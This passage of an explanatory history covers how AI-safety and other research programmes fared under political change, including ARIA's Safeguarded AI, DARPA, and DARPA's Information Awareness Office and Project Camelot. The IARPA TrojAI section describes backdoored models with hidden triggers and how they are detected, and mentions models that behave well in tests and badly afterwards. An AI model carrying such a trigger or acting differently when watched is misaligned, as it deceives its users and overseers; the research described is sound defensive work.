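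ARIA later also cancelled the second phase of the applications area. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan had assumed that developers might not make the most dangerous kinds of AI openly available, which proved wrong. The new plan, published in May 2026, is for an open-source toolkit that lets large numbers of AI agents write software along with proofs that it works, with cybersecurity as the main application. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the beginning, replaced Dalrymple, who stayed as an adviser. First-phase projects continued to their planned end dates.

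ARIA's programme moved from controlling dangerous AI towards using AI to secure other systems, a mandate shift as large as the American centre's in 2025. The original purpose has not disappeared, because proof-checking still lets people oversee work that AI does too fast for them to review. ARIA made the change for technical reasons, which it explained publicly. The change began eight months before Andy Burnham broke up ARIA's parent department, DSIT, so the break-up cannot have caused it.

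### What the ten-year clause protects

Section 8 of the UK's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* (2022) lets a minister dissolve ARIA by regulations, but not within ten years of the act's passing, so not before February 2032. Even then, the minister must consult ARIA and win a vote in both Houses of Parliament. Times Higher Education's *Ministers give 'high-risk' science funder 10 years to prove worth* (2021) reported that, when the government introduced the bill, it said that high-risk research needs patience and that it wanted to give ARIA long-term security.

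The clause stops a minister from closing the agency quickly, but it does not guarantee ARIA any money. Under section 4, the minister "may" make grants but does not have to, and can attach conditions, including repayment. A government could leave ARIA in existence with almost nothing to spend, much as the US Congress did to the Bureau of Mines. Parliament could also repeal the clause with an ordinary act.

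Ministers also appoint ARIA's chair and most of its other non-executive members, and can remove them on any grounds they consider appropriate. They can give ARIA binding directions in the interests of national security. They have less power over its executives, because the chair appoints all of them except the first chief executive, and a minister can block an appointment or remove an executive only on national security grounds.

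None of this protects a particular programme. The act does not mention AI, and ARIA was free to cancel the £18 million phase within days. But the clause made the end of DSIT less dangerous for ARIA. The act gives its powers to "the Secretary of State", which in British law means any minister of that rank, so ARIA's legal position did not depend on DSIT. By contrast, DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), which set out how the department oversaw the agency, conveyed no legal powers.

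### DARPA and IARPA

DARPA was funding related work well before 2023. Its Assured Autonomy programme, announced in 2017, supported research on ways to continually check the safety of vehicles and other machines that use machine learning. Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, a four-year programme announced in 2019, dealt with inputs designed to fool AI, such as an altered road sign. AI Quantified, which began in 2024, funds work on mathematical guarantees about what an AI system can and cannot do. DARPA usually ends a programme after about four years and replaces its managers every three to five, so someone else must take up the results of even a successful programme.

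That work continued after the change of government. The University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award* describes a project with New York University on tests that can help guarantee the accuracy and robustness of language models. Soheil Feizi, one of its leaders, calls the goal "a certifiable safety net". DARPA has long survived political trouble, although Congress shut down one of its offices in 2003 over fears of mass surveillance.

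The intelligence agencies' equivalent is the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Its TrojAI programme studied AI models with hidden triggers, called Trojans or backdoors. An attacker trains such a model to behave normally until it meets a particular signal. IARPA's *TrojAI* gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their uniforms, but labels anyone wearing a certain patch a civilian. Safety researchers also worry that a model could behave well during tests and badly afterwards even if no attacker planned it.

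IARPA held its first meeting for bidders in February 2019, started the programme in 2020 and extended it in 2022 to cover removing triggers as well as finding them. Four organisations led the research teams. The testers, who included NIST, planted triggers in some models and left others clean. Teams submitted detection software. NIST ran it on models the teams had not seen and posted the scores on a public leaderboard.

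The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), found two main ways of detecting a trigger. One looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. It is fast but works poorly on large models. The other reconstructs the trigger from the model's behaviour, which was arguably the most successful method but needs much more computing.

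Removing a trigger without damaging the model remains an unsolved problem. Reese and colleagues also found that models can acquire similar weaknesses by accident, for example by learning to associate cows with grass, and that some of the program's methods could help find and fix them. They call today's large language models a "security crisis" because the possible triggers are so numerous and subtle that the older detection methods no longer work.

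TrojAI ended at about its planned time. In May 2025, SIGNAL's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves 'Massive Scientific Impact'* (2025) described it as nearing completion. Three months later Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced that she would cut her office's staff by more than 40%. The cuts did not end TrojAI, whose final report came out in January 2026, but they may have made a successor less likely. Their effect on IARPA's other research is harder to establish.

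### Did the work survive under milder names?

DARPA and IARPA did not need to rename their work in 2025, because they had used words such as "robustness", "assurance" and "security" from the beginning. This made their work a poor target for politicians who saw AI safety as a cover for censorship. But it had also always been narrower. They mostly funded research on how an enemy might deceive or sabotage a model, a subject NSF had excluded from its programme, so continuing their work does not replace NSF's.

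AI Forge, a joint DARPA and NSF scheme, is the best evidence that broader safety research has returned under another description. It covers interpretability, control and robustness, which the White House told the two agencies and CAISI to prioritise in its 2025 AI Action Plan. Granted AI, a grant-writing service, reported that the scheme would offer universities about $750,000 to $3 million per project, that a non-profit would run it with CAISI taking part, and that researchers would have to share their results as open source. The agencies hoped to launch it in summer 2026.

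AI Forge could fund research similar to what NSF's earlier programme supported, and its grants may be larger. However, its projects last at most a year, while the earlier programme's lasted three or four. A year is enough for a team that already has staff and an idea, but too short to support a doctoral student.

### How the four compare

| | NSF: Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | ARIA: Safeguarded AI | DARPA: robust and assured AI | IARPA: TrojAI |
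|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Two rounds, 2023 and 2024, with grants of up to four years | Funding in phases, which ARIA can cancel | About four years per programme | 2020 to about 2025, extended once |
| Legal protection | Statute for the agency, none for the programme | Ministers cannot dissolve the agency before February 2032; none for the programme | None for individual programmes | None for the programme |
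| Openness | Researchers publish as academics | Open-source toolkit, but the agency is outside the Freedom of Information Act | Varies, since some military work is secret | Public data, leaderboard and final report |
| Exposure to a change of government | High | Moderate, mainly through its budget | Low while the subject serves defence | Moderate, through cuts to its parent |

In the United States, at least, usefulness to the president's priorities protected a subject better than its funder's legal status did. NSF has had its own statute since 1950 and the support of Congress's appropriations committees, yet its grant holders suffered most (last row of the table). DARPA's programmes have no such protection, but both parties want the weapons and defences that DARPA works on.

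IARPA is also more open than one would expect of an intelligence agency. TrojAI's data and final report remain available to any researcher, while officials stopped CAISI, a civilian testing centre, from publishing its reviews of American models in 2026. The difference probably arose because IARPA's testers built their own flawed models for outsiders to examine, so publishing results did not expose any company's product or any weakness in a system people were using.

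The fixed terms make it hard to say how much safety research was lost to the upheavals. Closing a permanent safety unit at NSF in 2025 would have been visible, but the programme reached its scheduled end, and the decision on whether to start another fell in the years when NSF was cancelling grants and its leadership was changing. NSF might have renewed the programme in calmer times, or it might have moved on anyway, as funders often do. Open Philanthropy, which had helped run the programme, was able to continue without NSF. In early 2025 it offered about $40 million of its own for technical AI safety research, twice the programme's budget.

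## DARPA's Information Awareness Office, 2002–2003

In 2003 Congress closed the Information Awareness Office, one of DARPA's eight technical offices, because of a single project to find terrorists by searching databases of personal records. The office ran seventeen other programmes, on subjects including machine translation, the early detection of epidemics and a market for forecasting political events. Some of these had never handled personal records, but they had the same director and disputed budget.

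### Poindexter's return

The director was John Poindexter, a retired admiral who had been Ronald Reagan's national security adviser. In that post he oversaw the secret sale of missiles to Iran in exchange for American hostages, and passed the proceeds to the Contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua. A court convicted him of several felonies in 1990, but an appeals court overturned the convictions a year later.

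By 2001 Poindexter was a senior vice president at Syntek Technologies, which helped DARPA design early-warning systems against terrorism. On 15 October, five weeks after the September 11 attacks, he presented DARPA's director, Tony Tether, with a plan titled "A Manhattan Project for Counter-Terrorism". According to Government Executive's *Two controversial counter-terror programs share parallels* (2006), Tether offered to fund it if Poindexter returned to government to run it.

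DARPA opened the office in January 2002, which Tether could do without an act of Congress. DARPA explained in its *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) that it wanted to bring scattered counter-terrorism work together in one office. It moved in existing programmes, some dating back to fiscal 2000, and then added new ones. It also put all its language research there, including a handheld translator for soldiers that it had no plan to use in Poindexter's project. This was a reasonable way to organise the work, but it tied the translation researchers' funding to Poindexter's reputation.

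### Total Information Awareness

Poindexter's main project, Total Information Awareness (TIA), was based on the idea that terrorists leave traces before they attack. The hijackers of September 2001 had crossed the border, bought plane tickets with credit cards and taken flying lessons. Under the plan, experts would imagine an attack in detail and work out which purchases and journeys it required. Analysts would search databases for records that fitted the pattern and use software to find links between the people involved. They would then debate competing explanations with colleagues in other agencies and present options to officials.

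Such a search can flag mostly innocent people even if the software is very good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 terrorists live among 300 million people, and that the software flags 99% of the terrorists and 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 990 terrorists and about 300,000 innocent people, so each person flagged would have roughly a 0.3% chance of being a terrorist. David Jensen, a University of Massachusetts researcher whom the office funded, acknowledged that "high numbers of false positives can result". DARPA answered that some of its tools would start from people or places already under suspicion, and that this would greatly reduce false alarms. It also admitted that it did not yet know whether the method would be accurate enough.

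DARPA said it tested its tools only on artificial data and on intelligence that agencies already held lawfully. Its critics were more worried about what agencies would do with the tools once they worked. DARPA partly accepted this concern, and was funding research on software that would hide names until an analyst had permission to see them and would permanently record every search.

Poindexter at first intended to classify TIA, but DARPA made the programme public, which helped attract new ideas. Only the test network was secret. It linked computers at the NSA, the CIA and several military commands, and by August 2003 it had 320 users. Pentagon investigators used its software to look for connections among interrogation reports from Guantanamo Bay.

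### From a newspaper column to a new name

Technology journalists had written about TIA without causing much alarm until November 2002, when William Safire attacked it as Orwellian in his New York Times column and reminded readers of Poindexter's role in Iran-Contra. Poindexter later said he had feared his past would taint the project. After the column appeared, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld barred him from speaking in public, which left the office without its chief advocate just as the criticism began.

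Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, led the opposition in Congress. The Senate voted in January 2003 to block TIA, and a version of Wyden's amendment became law in February as part of a spending bill. The law required DARPA to report within 90 days. CBS News reported that it allowed the research to continue but barred using the tools against Americans in the United States without specific approval from Congress. Republicans held the White House and both chambers, and some of them, including Senator Charles Grassley, also wanted limits on data mining.

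In the report it delivered on 20 May, DARPA announced that TIA now stood for Terrorism Information Awareness. A footnote explained that the old name had led some people to think the government was building dossiers on citizens. The ACLU's *Pentagon Releases Report on Cyber-Surveillance System's Privacy Threat* (2003) quotes Barry Steinhardt, an ACLU director, who called it grimly appropriate that officials were selling an Orwellian programme "in such an Orwellian manner".

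The change of name accomplished almost nothing. Poindexter was still in charge, the programmes and their budgets were the same, and the mission statement that DARPA printed in the same report still set the goal of "total information awareness". In June Wyden told a reporter he remained "deeply concerned" (Mark 2003, *Wyden Questions Pentagon's TIA Report*). DARPA had tried to answer an objection to the project's purpose by changing its name. By contrast, when the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI in 2025, it also received new duties, and the officials who chose the new name shared the critics' dislike of the old one.

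By July the House had voted to let the research continue but limit its use on Americans, while the Senate had voted to stop the funding. Nextgov's *DARPA seeks funding* (2003) quotes Robert Popp, Poindexter's deputy, as saying "We're working the Hill. I'll leave it at that."

### The Policy Analysis Market

Another of the office's programmes, FutureMAP, gave Congress a second reason to be angry. It tested whether betting markets could forecast events that mattered to the Pentagon. Robin Hanson, a George Mason University economist who worked on the programme, published its history on his university page as *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*. He traces it to Michael Foster, a National Science Foundation manager who persuaded DARPA to fund the research. DARPA first invited proposals in May 2001, before the September attacks and before Poindexter's office existed. It put the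 programme under Poindexter in 2002, though Hanson never met him.

A prediction market contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. A price of 20 cents implies a 20% chance. A trader who thinks the true chance is 30% expects to gain 10 cents on each contract and buys, which pushes the price up. People with better information therefore have a reason to reveal it through their trades. Such markets had already done well at predicting elections, film revenues and printer sales.

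Hanson's team wanted to forecast how events depend on one another, for example whether moving American troops out of Saudi Arabia would make the country less stable. Traders could bet on combinations of events. Suppose contracts that pay $1 cost 20 cents for a withdrawal, 25 cents for rising unrest, and 8 cents for both. The implied chance of unrest is then 8 ÷ 20, or 40%, if the troops leave, and (25 − 8) ÷ 80, or about 21%, if they stay. An official could read this as a warning against withdrawal, but the prices don't prove that leaving would cause the unrest. Traders might instead expect the government to withdraw if it saw trouble coming.

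A hundred yes-or-no questions have more than 10^30 possible combinations of answers, so a trader who wants to bet on one combination will rarely find somebody to take the other side. A dozen students who tried an early version made only about a dozen trades in a few days. The team solved this with an automated market maker, a program that quotes a price for any combination and trades with anyone. In a laboratory test, six traders using this kind of system set 255 separate prices in five minutes, enough to cover every combination of eight yes-or-no questions. The system was the most accurate of the methods the team compared. Since the program loses money to well-informed traders, the team budgeted $50,000 for its losses and limited each bet to a few tens of dollars.

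Net Exchange, the company leading this part of FutureMAP, called its project the Policy Analysis Market. Traders would forecast military activity, political instability, economic growth and American involvement every three months for each of eight countries in and around the Middle East. They would also bet on worldwide figures such as trade, American military casualties, and Western deaths and injuries from terrorism. A hundred testers, each with $100 from the project, were to start on 1 September 2003, and public trading was to open the following January.

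On 28 July Wyden and Byron Dorgan, a Democratic senator from North Dakota, held a news conference and accused the Pentagon of planning to let people bet on terrorist attacks. Critics called the project grotesque. Their evidence came from the project's website, where a sample screen in the background listed the assassination of Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, and a North Korean missile attack as possible topics. The Pentagon cancelled the market the next morning. Hanson writes that between the news conference and the cancellation, no one from Congress asked the team whether the charge was true or whether the team could drop the offensive parts.

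The Pentagon also ended the rest of FutureMAP, though the other groups in the program had not designed the website. A second company had been developing markets on other questions, and half a dozen research teams had just received $100,000 each for related work.

### Whether the parent sank the market

Hanson calls the senators' charge false, and his account of the plans supports him on individual attacks. However, traders would have been able to bet on the total number of Western casualties. In its May report, two months before the charge, DARPA had also illustrated FutureMAP with the question "Will terrorists attack Israel with bioweapons in the next year?" and described a contract that would pay $1 if an attack took place. A senator who relied on that description had good reason to believe the accusation.

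Poindexter's office harmed the market by putting its funding at risk and by linking it to his name. Hanson says that the Senate had already voted to cancel the office's funding, including all of FutureMAP's, because of privacy concerns about TIA that had nothing to do with betting. The market might therefore have ended that autumn even without a scandal. Poindexter's name also shaped the coverage. *DARPA designing terror market* (2003), an article on Military.com, opened by saying that the man behind the "notorious" TIA database was "at it again". Government Executive noted in 2006 that economists had praised the idea but that it looked perverse once people connected it with Poindexter.

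Hanson's explanation at the time put less weight on the parent agency. In Nextgov's *DOD's misguided bet on the future* (2003), he blamed "unfortunate examples used on the Web site", which some senators had "spun to betting on terrorism". That supports the opposing view, that people objected to the market itself. Many of them dislike the idea of anyone making money from a killing, whoever runs the market, and some feared that a terrorist could profit from an attack or mislead analysts by trading. The low betting limits mostly dealt with the fear that terrorists would profit, and the team had been running experiments on price manipulation from the start, but neither addressed the moral objection.

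Later events partly test whether the outcry was about the betting or about Poindexter. From 2011 IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, ran a large forecasting tournament in which university teams predicted hundreds of political and military events, including armed clashes and the fall of governments. George Mason University entered a team that included Hanson and used a combinatorial market. The tournament caused no comparable outcry, but its forecasters did not stake their own money and IARPA's director was not a national figure from an old scandal. Either or both of these differences could explain the milder reaction. Real-money markets still meet opposition even though Poindexter is not involved. The Cato Institute, introducing an interview with Hanson, describes a policy backlash and lawmakers' anger about insider trading.

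The evidence suggests that the website and DARPA's bioweapons example started the scandal, and that the parent office's reputation led to the programme's cancellation within a day. An office that Congress trusted would probably have had time to remove the examples and explain the betting limits. DARPA was still trying to save TIA and had little reason to defend a $3 million programme. Hanson says DARPA made no public comment.

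The market also damaged the office. Wyden told Government Executive that discovering the market gave him another incentive to end TIA (*Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness*, 2003). Within two days of the market's cancellation, news outlets reported that Poindexter would leave, and the Pentagon forced him to resign in August.

### The law that closed the office

In September, House and Senate negotiators on the defence spending bill for fiscal 2004 ordered DARPA to terminate the office immediately. Their statement, in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), listed the only programmes DARPA could continue, which the negotiators said were not part of TIA. DARPA had to move these programmes to its other offices. Congress passed the bill on 25 September, and it became law five days later.

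Section 8131 of the law, a funding rider, prohibited every government department from spending money on TIA, "any successor program" or the individual components that DARPA had developed, so renaming TIA again would not have preserved its funding. Congress made an exception for a programme of "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for foreign intelligence on terrorism. A classified annex described this programme, and the secret intelligence budget would fund it. Agencies could use the results only abroad or against people who were not American citizens.

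The table gives the amounts that the president had requested for fiscal 2004. The fates come from the negotiators' statement and later reporting.

| Programme | Purpose | 2004 request | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIA | Combine the other programmes' tools in one system for analysts | $20.0m | Moved to the classified budget as "Basketball" |
| Genoa II | Help analysts in different agencies reason together | $20.4m | Moved to the classified budget as "Topsail" |
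| Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery | Find connections between people, places and events in text | $10.3m | Part moved to the classified budget |
| Genisys | Let analysts search many databases as one | $7.2m | Ended at DARPA |
| Genisys Privacy Protection | Hide identities and record misuse | $4.0m | Ended |
| Human Identification at a Distance | Recognise people by face, body or movement | $4.3m | Ended at DARPA |
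| Next-Generation Face Recognition | Recognise faces outdoors and in poor conditions | $7.0m | Stopped before it began |
| Activity, Recognition and Monitoring | Spot suspicious behaviour with cameras and other sensors | $5.5m | Stopped before it began |
| Scalable Social Network Analysis | Distinguish terrorist cells from ordinary groups | $3.3m | Stopped before it began |
| MisInformation Detection | Detect deliberate falsehoods in public sources | $5.0m | Ended at DARPA |
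| FutureMAP | Forecast events with markets | $3.0m | Cancelled in July 2003 |
| EARS, TIDES and GALE | Transcribe, translate and summarise foreign speech and text | $46.3m | Continued at DARPA by name |
| Babylon and Symphony | Translate and hold spoken dialogue for troops in the field | $10.9m | Continued at DARPA by name |
| Bio-ALIRT | Detect a biological attack early from data such as medicine sales | $6.3m | Continued at DARPA by name, without its privacy research |
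| Wargaming the Asymmetric Environment | Predict the behaviour of particular terrorist groups | $8.2m | Continued at DARPA by name |
| Rapid Analytical Wargaming | Simulate political and military crises quickly | $7.5m | Continued at DARPA by name |

The requests add up to about $169 million. Programmes that stayed at DARPA accounted for $79 million, or 47%. They included the language research, the largest item in the office, although Fox News' *Pentagon terror surveillance project sharply trimmed* described the surviving programmes as small. TIA and Genoa II, which moved to the classified budget, accounted for another $40 million, and the link-discovery programme, which partly moved, for $10 million. That leaves about $39 million, less than a quarter of the total, for programmes with no known successor. The true share may be smaller, because congressional officials refused to say which projects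 they had transferred.

Congress had been fairly careful about where it cut. DARPA's May report had separated the programmes that would raise serious privacy questions if used on Americans from those of "secondary interest". DARPA lost every programme in the first group but only two in the second. Links to TIA can't explain this division, since DARPA had also planned to feed the wargaming and language tools into TIA, and had already used the translation software in all of TIA's experiments.

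The two exceptions were Genoa II, which survived on intelligence funding, and FutureMAP. The clearest losses from collateral risk were therefore FutureMAP and the office's privacy research, which a campaign to protect privacy had ended. Teresa Lunt of the Palo Alto Research Center had been building software to hide names and track misuse. She offered it to the intelligence agencies' research office, but by her account in CBS News' *Privacy Safeguards Quietly Killed* (2004), the office did not want to enter an area that Congress had declined to fund. Latanya Sweeney of Carnegie Mellon University had developed similar protection for Bio-ALIRT's health data. DARPA paid for her software but not for a public field test, although Congress had spared Bio-ALIRT.

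The closure also hurt contractors. Doug Lenat, president of the Texas company Cycorp, said that it had left his firm with a seven-figure deficit.

### The part that went secret

Much of the classified work went to the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), a small office at the NSA's headquarters that funded research for all the intelligence agencies. CIA director George Tenet had founded it in 1998 on DARPA's model. It had eight technologists and a secret budget, and it did not appear in the *United States Government Manual* (Sniffen, 2004, *Pentagon's terrorism research lives on at other agencies*). Lewis used that directory to calculate how often agencies end, so his data would not include an office like ARDA.

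Shane Harris identified the transferred projects in National Journal's *TIA Lives On* (2006). Hicks & Associates, a Virginia consulting firm, had won a $19 million contract in 2002 to build TIA's prototype. After the ban, one of its executives e-mailed subcontractors that a new sponsor would let them continue much of their work under the name Basketball. Another employee reminded the staff that TIA had ended and that they should refer to it that way. Genoa II became Topsail. The test network also got a new name but kept its schedule of experiments.

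DARPA's name change in May had failed under public scrutiny, but these changes succeeded because almost nobody outside the intelligence agencies knew the new names. Steve Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists told Sniffen that the congressional action looked like "a shell game". That is a little unfair to Congress, which had openly written the exception into the law and limited how agencies could use the tools. But the public and many legislators could not find out whether the agencies were obeying those limits.

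According to Government Executive, ARDA dropped the privacy project and the work on audit trails, which would have recorded any abuse by users. In a separate law that autumn, Congress had said that agencies should develop privacy protections alongside such tools and "not as an afterthought". Moving the research out of public view made that harder to enforce.

In February 2006 Senator Wyden, who had done the most to close the office, asked the director of national intelligence and the head of the FBI whether Poindexter's projects had moved to other agencies. Both said they did not know. Michael Hayden, who had run the NSA when the transfer took place, said he would like to answer in closed session. By then the NSA was in trouble over its domestic eavesdropping, but Harris found no proof that it had used TIA's tools for this. Former officials told him that some of the tools had crashed under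 the volume of data when the agency tried them earlier.

ARDA already had a similar programme. In September 2002 it had awarded $64 million for Novel Intelligence from Massive Data, which aimed to find important patterns in very large collections of information. At least six of the programme's contractors also worked for Poindexter, but Congress left it alone. Secrecy News (2003) noted that it had a minimal public profile and no polarising figure like Poindexter to unite its opponents. The two programmes also differed in substance, since ARDA said it had given its researchers no government or private data. Even so, their fates would probably have differed less if the public had known as much about ARDA as about DARPA.

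A secret budget did not guarantee survival either. In early 2006 the Air Force laboratory that managed Topsail's contracts said it was cancelling the programme for lack of funds, and there was no public debate about the decision. ARDA was renamed the same year and became part of IARPA in 2007, so the agency that later brought back forecasting had absorbed the one that took in TIA.

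## Military research funding in the Vietnam years

The 2003 law that closed DARPA's Information Awareness Office dealt only with that office and the tools it had built. In the 1960s, two controversies about the American military led to rules that covered research across several agencies. The first began with an Army study in Latin America, and the second with a complaint that the Pentagon was funding too much of the country's science.

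### Project Camelot

The Special Operations Research Office (SORO) was an Army-funded research group at American University in Washington. In 1964 it began planning Project Camelot, a study of why societies break out in violent revolt and what governments could do to prevent it. The Army expected to help friendly governments fight guerrillas and wanted early warning of where it would be needed.

*Counterinsurgency on Contract* (Rohde, 2007) reconstructs the plan for Camelot from SORO's papers. In the first year, researchers would build a model of the conditions that lead to internal war. They would check it against 21 past conflicts, from Argentina's revolution of 1943 to Turkey's coup of 1960, and then study five countries that seemed close to revolution, probably Bolivia, Colombia, Paraguay, Peru and Venezuela. Finally, they would test the model's predictions by studying one more country.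 The Army planned to spend $4 million to $6 million over three or four years, which would have made Camelot the largest American social science project since the Second World War.

Chile was not on the list, but in spring 1965 Hugo Nutini, an anthropologist at the University of Pittsburgh, arranged with SORO to look into doing research there during a trip on other business. He told Chilean academics that NSF was paying for the project. Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist teaching in Santiago, had turned down an invitation to join Camelot and had a copy of a SORO document that named the Army as the sponsor. He showed it to Chilean colleagues, and newspapers on the left and right denounced a "Pentagon plot". Ralph Dungan, the US ambassador, had known nothing about the project and cabled Washington in mid-June to demand an explanation.

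For two weeks the State and Defense Departments blamed each other. Then someone, almost certainly a State Department official, leaked the story to the American press, and Senator Eugene McCarthy called for an inquiry. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara cancelled Camelot on 8 July, a few hours before the congressional hearing and about three months before the study was due to start.

Historians such as Mark Solovey have treated the Camelot affair as the moment when American scholars began to doubt that military-funded research could be objective. Rohde finds little sign of this in 1965. Most of the American social scientists who commented defended the project, and many were angrier with the State Department than with the Pentagon. She attributes the cancellation to a turf war. The Defense Department had more than $20 million for social research that year and the State Department's research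 bureau had $125,000, so diplomats used the scandal to gain some control over research they could not afford to do themselves. This explains the speed of the cancellation better than any dispute about the quality of the science, though the diplomats also had a real grievance, having objected weeks earlier that Camelot's plan to study French-Canadian separatism could damage relations with Canada.

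### A rule for everyone else's research

On 2 August President Johnson ordered Secretary of State Dean Rusk to set up a clearance procedure. In his *Letter to the Secretary of State on Social Science Research* (1965), Johnson wrote that the government should not sponsor any foreign research that Rusk judged harmful to foreign relations. The State Department created a Foreign Affairs Research Council to review projects that involved foreign travel or contact with foreigners. The council's authority covered the armed services, the CIA, the foreign aid agency, the overseas information agency and the arms control agency, most of which had played no part in Camelot. Grants to universities were exempt.

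The council refused only six of the 284 studies it reviewed in its first two years, about 2%. It also shaped studies it approved. In the first year it attached extra conditions to 40% of projects, such as greater secrecy or closer coordination with American embassies. It did not consider scientific merit, and few of its staff had any training in social science.

Some researchers suffered without any review of their work. Dale Johnson, an American studying Chilean industrialists, was denounced in Chile's Chamber of Deputies for "Yankee espionage". Lyle McAlister, a SORO subcontractor studying the military in Latin America, was free to design his own research until the Army restricted his fieldwork.

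The Army barred SORO's staff from speaking publicly about their work or contacting foreign scientists without permission. UPI's *'Project Camelot' Fizzle Brings Cut in Army Funds* (1965) reported that the Senate cut $1.1 million from the defence spending bill because of the affair. As many as fifty SORO employees faced losing their jobs, and three of its most senior researchers left. In 1966 SORO became the Center for Research in Social Systems because its old name was tainted, and in 1969 American University cut its ties with it.

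The Army continued its research on insurgency after Camelot was canceled. The next day, it told SORO to divide Camelot's subject into small studies and to avoid stating their common purpose. The Pentagon then ordered officials to classify any document that implied American involvement in another country's internal affairs. Critics had wanted military research to be more open, but their protest made it more secret. The closure of Poindexter's office in 2003 had the same effect.

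### The Mansfield Amendment

Senator J. William Fulbright, an Arkansas Democrat who had criticised Camelot, challenged military research more broadly in 1969. Southwick (1969), in *New U.S. Law May Limit Harvard Defense Research*, credits him with the provision that became section 203 of the military authorisation act for fiscal 1970. The section, better known as the Mansfield Amendment after Senate majority leader Mike Mansfield, who championed it, barred the Defense Department from using money authorised by the act for any research project or study unless it had "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

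Mansfield wanted civilian agencies, especially NSF, to pay for more of the country's basic science. According to the magazine Physics Today, he said the Defense Department had spent $400 million in the past fiscal year on research unrelated to its missions. Officials replied that the figure covered all their relatively basic research, much of which had current or potential military uses.

In April 1970 Mansfield asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, how the department had applied the rule. The figures below come from GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*. DARPA was then called ARPA.

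| Organisation | Projects reviewed | Disqualified | Share | 1970 money in disqualified projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 1,579 | 64 | 4.1% | $0.4m |
| Navy | 2,493 | 219 | 8.8% | $4.6m |
| Air Force | 1,896 | 151 | 8.0% | $3.9m |
| ARPA | 403 | 0 | 0% | None |
| Defense Atomic Support Agency | 258 | 0 | 0% | None |

The disqualified projects accounted for about 2% of the $379 million available for basic research that year. The services had already paid for most of that work or were doing it in their own laboratories, so they cancelled only $2.2 million of planned spending. The eventual loss was larger, because the services usually renewed a project's funding each year for many years. The 72 Air Force projects funded in 1970 had received nearly $19 million in earlier years.

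The Defense Department never defined a "direct and apparent relationship", and officials told GAO that the right phrases could make nearly any project seem relevant. Decisions therefore depended on who reviewed the project. In one group of 200 Navy physics projects, the scientists who ran the programme rejected five and their superiors rejected 47. Air Force reviewers rejected 88 astronomy projects, but a senior official restored 73 because he thought they could help with communications and surveillance. The Navy ended a 14-year study of preventing tooth decay through diet, partly because most sailors served only a short time.

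The House voted in May 1970 to drop the restriction, and that autumn the two chambers agreed on a weaker version for the following year, so the strict test applied to only one year's funding. Under the new version, a project needed only a "potential relationship" to a military function or operation, and the Secretary of Defense decided whether it had one.

### How much the amendment did

Some evidence suggests that the amendment had effects far beyond those 434 projects. Physics Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203* (1970) reported that the department was also applying the test to money left over from earlier years, which the law did not cover. In April 1970 the Navy decided to drop its programmes in fundamental physics and elementary particle physics. Programme managers now had to justify every project in writing, which gave them a reason to avoid anything hard to explain to a congressional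 committee.

*Retreating from Science*, a 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, finds that Defense Department funding of university research fell by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s and never fully recovered. It attributes the fall to political pressure. As a result, universities employed fewer scientists, trained fewer PhDs and produced less research. Young scientists with defence funding in 1970, who had no part in the war or the dispute over who should fund science, were more likely than their peers to leave universities, many of them for industry.

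The other reading is that the amendment mostly influenced which projects were cut, while a shrinking budget determined how many. Grant Hansen, the Air Force's assistant secretary for research, told Physics Today that the projects in doubt under section 203 were worth far less than the drop in his budget. The Air Force used the test "primarily to establish which programs should be affected" by cuts it had to make anyway.

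Hansen's account fits the 1970 figures well, because a rule that disqualified 2% of the money cannot by itself explain a fall of two-thirds. But his account does not explain why the budget kept falling after Congress had weakened the rule. Opposition to the war and to military research on campuses was probably part of the reason. In 1970 the House Armed Services Committee, which disliked section 203, was considering whether to deny defence research money to universities where protesters disrupted lectures. The amendment was part of a wider quarrel between Congress, the Pentagon and the universities, and its effect is hard to separate from the rest.

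### ARPA's artificial intelligence research

The same disagreement appears in histories of AI. As the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) explains, the field depended largely on public money, and most of the federal share came from ARPA. A common account is that ARPA gave a few AI laboratories generous grants with few conditions during the 1960s, and that the amendment then forced it to demand military applications, which helped bring on the first "AI winter" of reduced funding and low confidence in the 1970s.

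ARPA's record in 1970 gives that account little support. The agency disqualified none of its projects, even though GAO doubted the military relevance of several, including a $9.6 million effort at two universities to develop computer methods for behavioural scientists. ARPA's director testified that he and his deputy had reviewed every project in late 1967 and early 1968 and steered the agency towards defence needs. In his view, section 203 reinforced this existing policy, and its main new requirement was a written statement of each project's relevance.

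The timing is also awkward, because George Heilmeier, the DARPA director best known for pressing AI researchers to show military results, took over in 1975, more than four years after Congress had relaxed the rule. Whether there was an AI winter in the 1970s is itself disputed. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that the AI community grew steadily during the decade despite its setbacks. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, a history of DARPA's AI programme of the 1980s, use the milder heading "AI Autumn".

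The amendment may still have affected AI research by making written military justifications routine, so that a later director could more easily insist on them. But it did not directly end ARPA's AI projects, and the agency's own leaders probably did more to change the projects' direction.

### The materials laboratories change homes

ARPA had also been supporting twelve university laboratories that studied materials such as metals, crystals and semiconductors. It signed the first three contracts in 1960, with Cornell, Northwestern and the University of Pennsylvania. Each laboratory brought together physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers, and each university divided a block of money among its own researchers.

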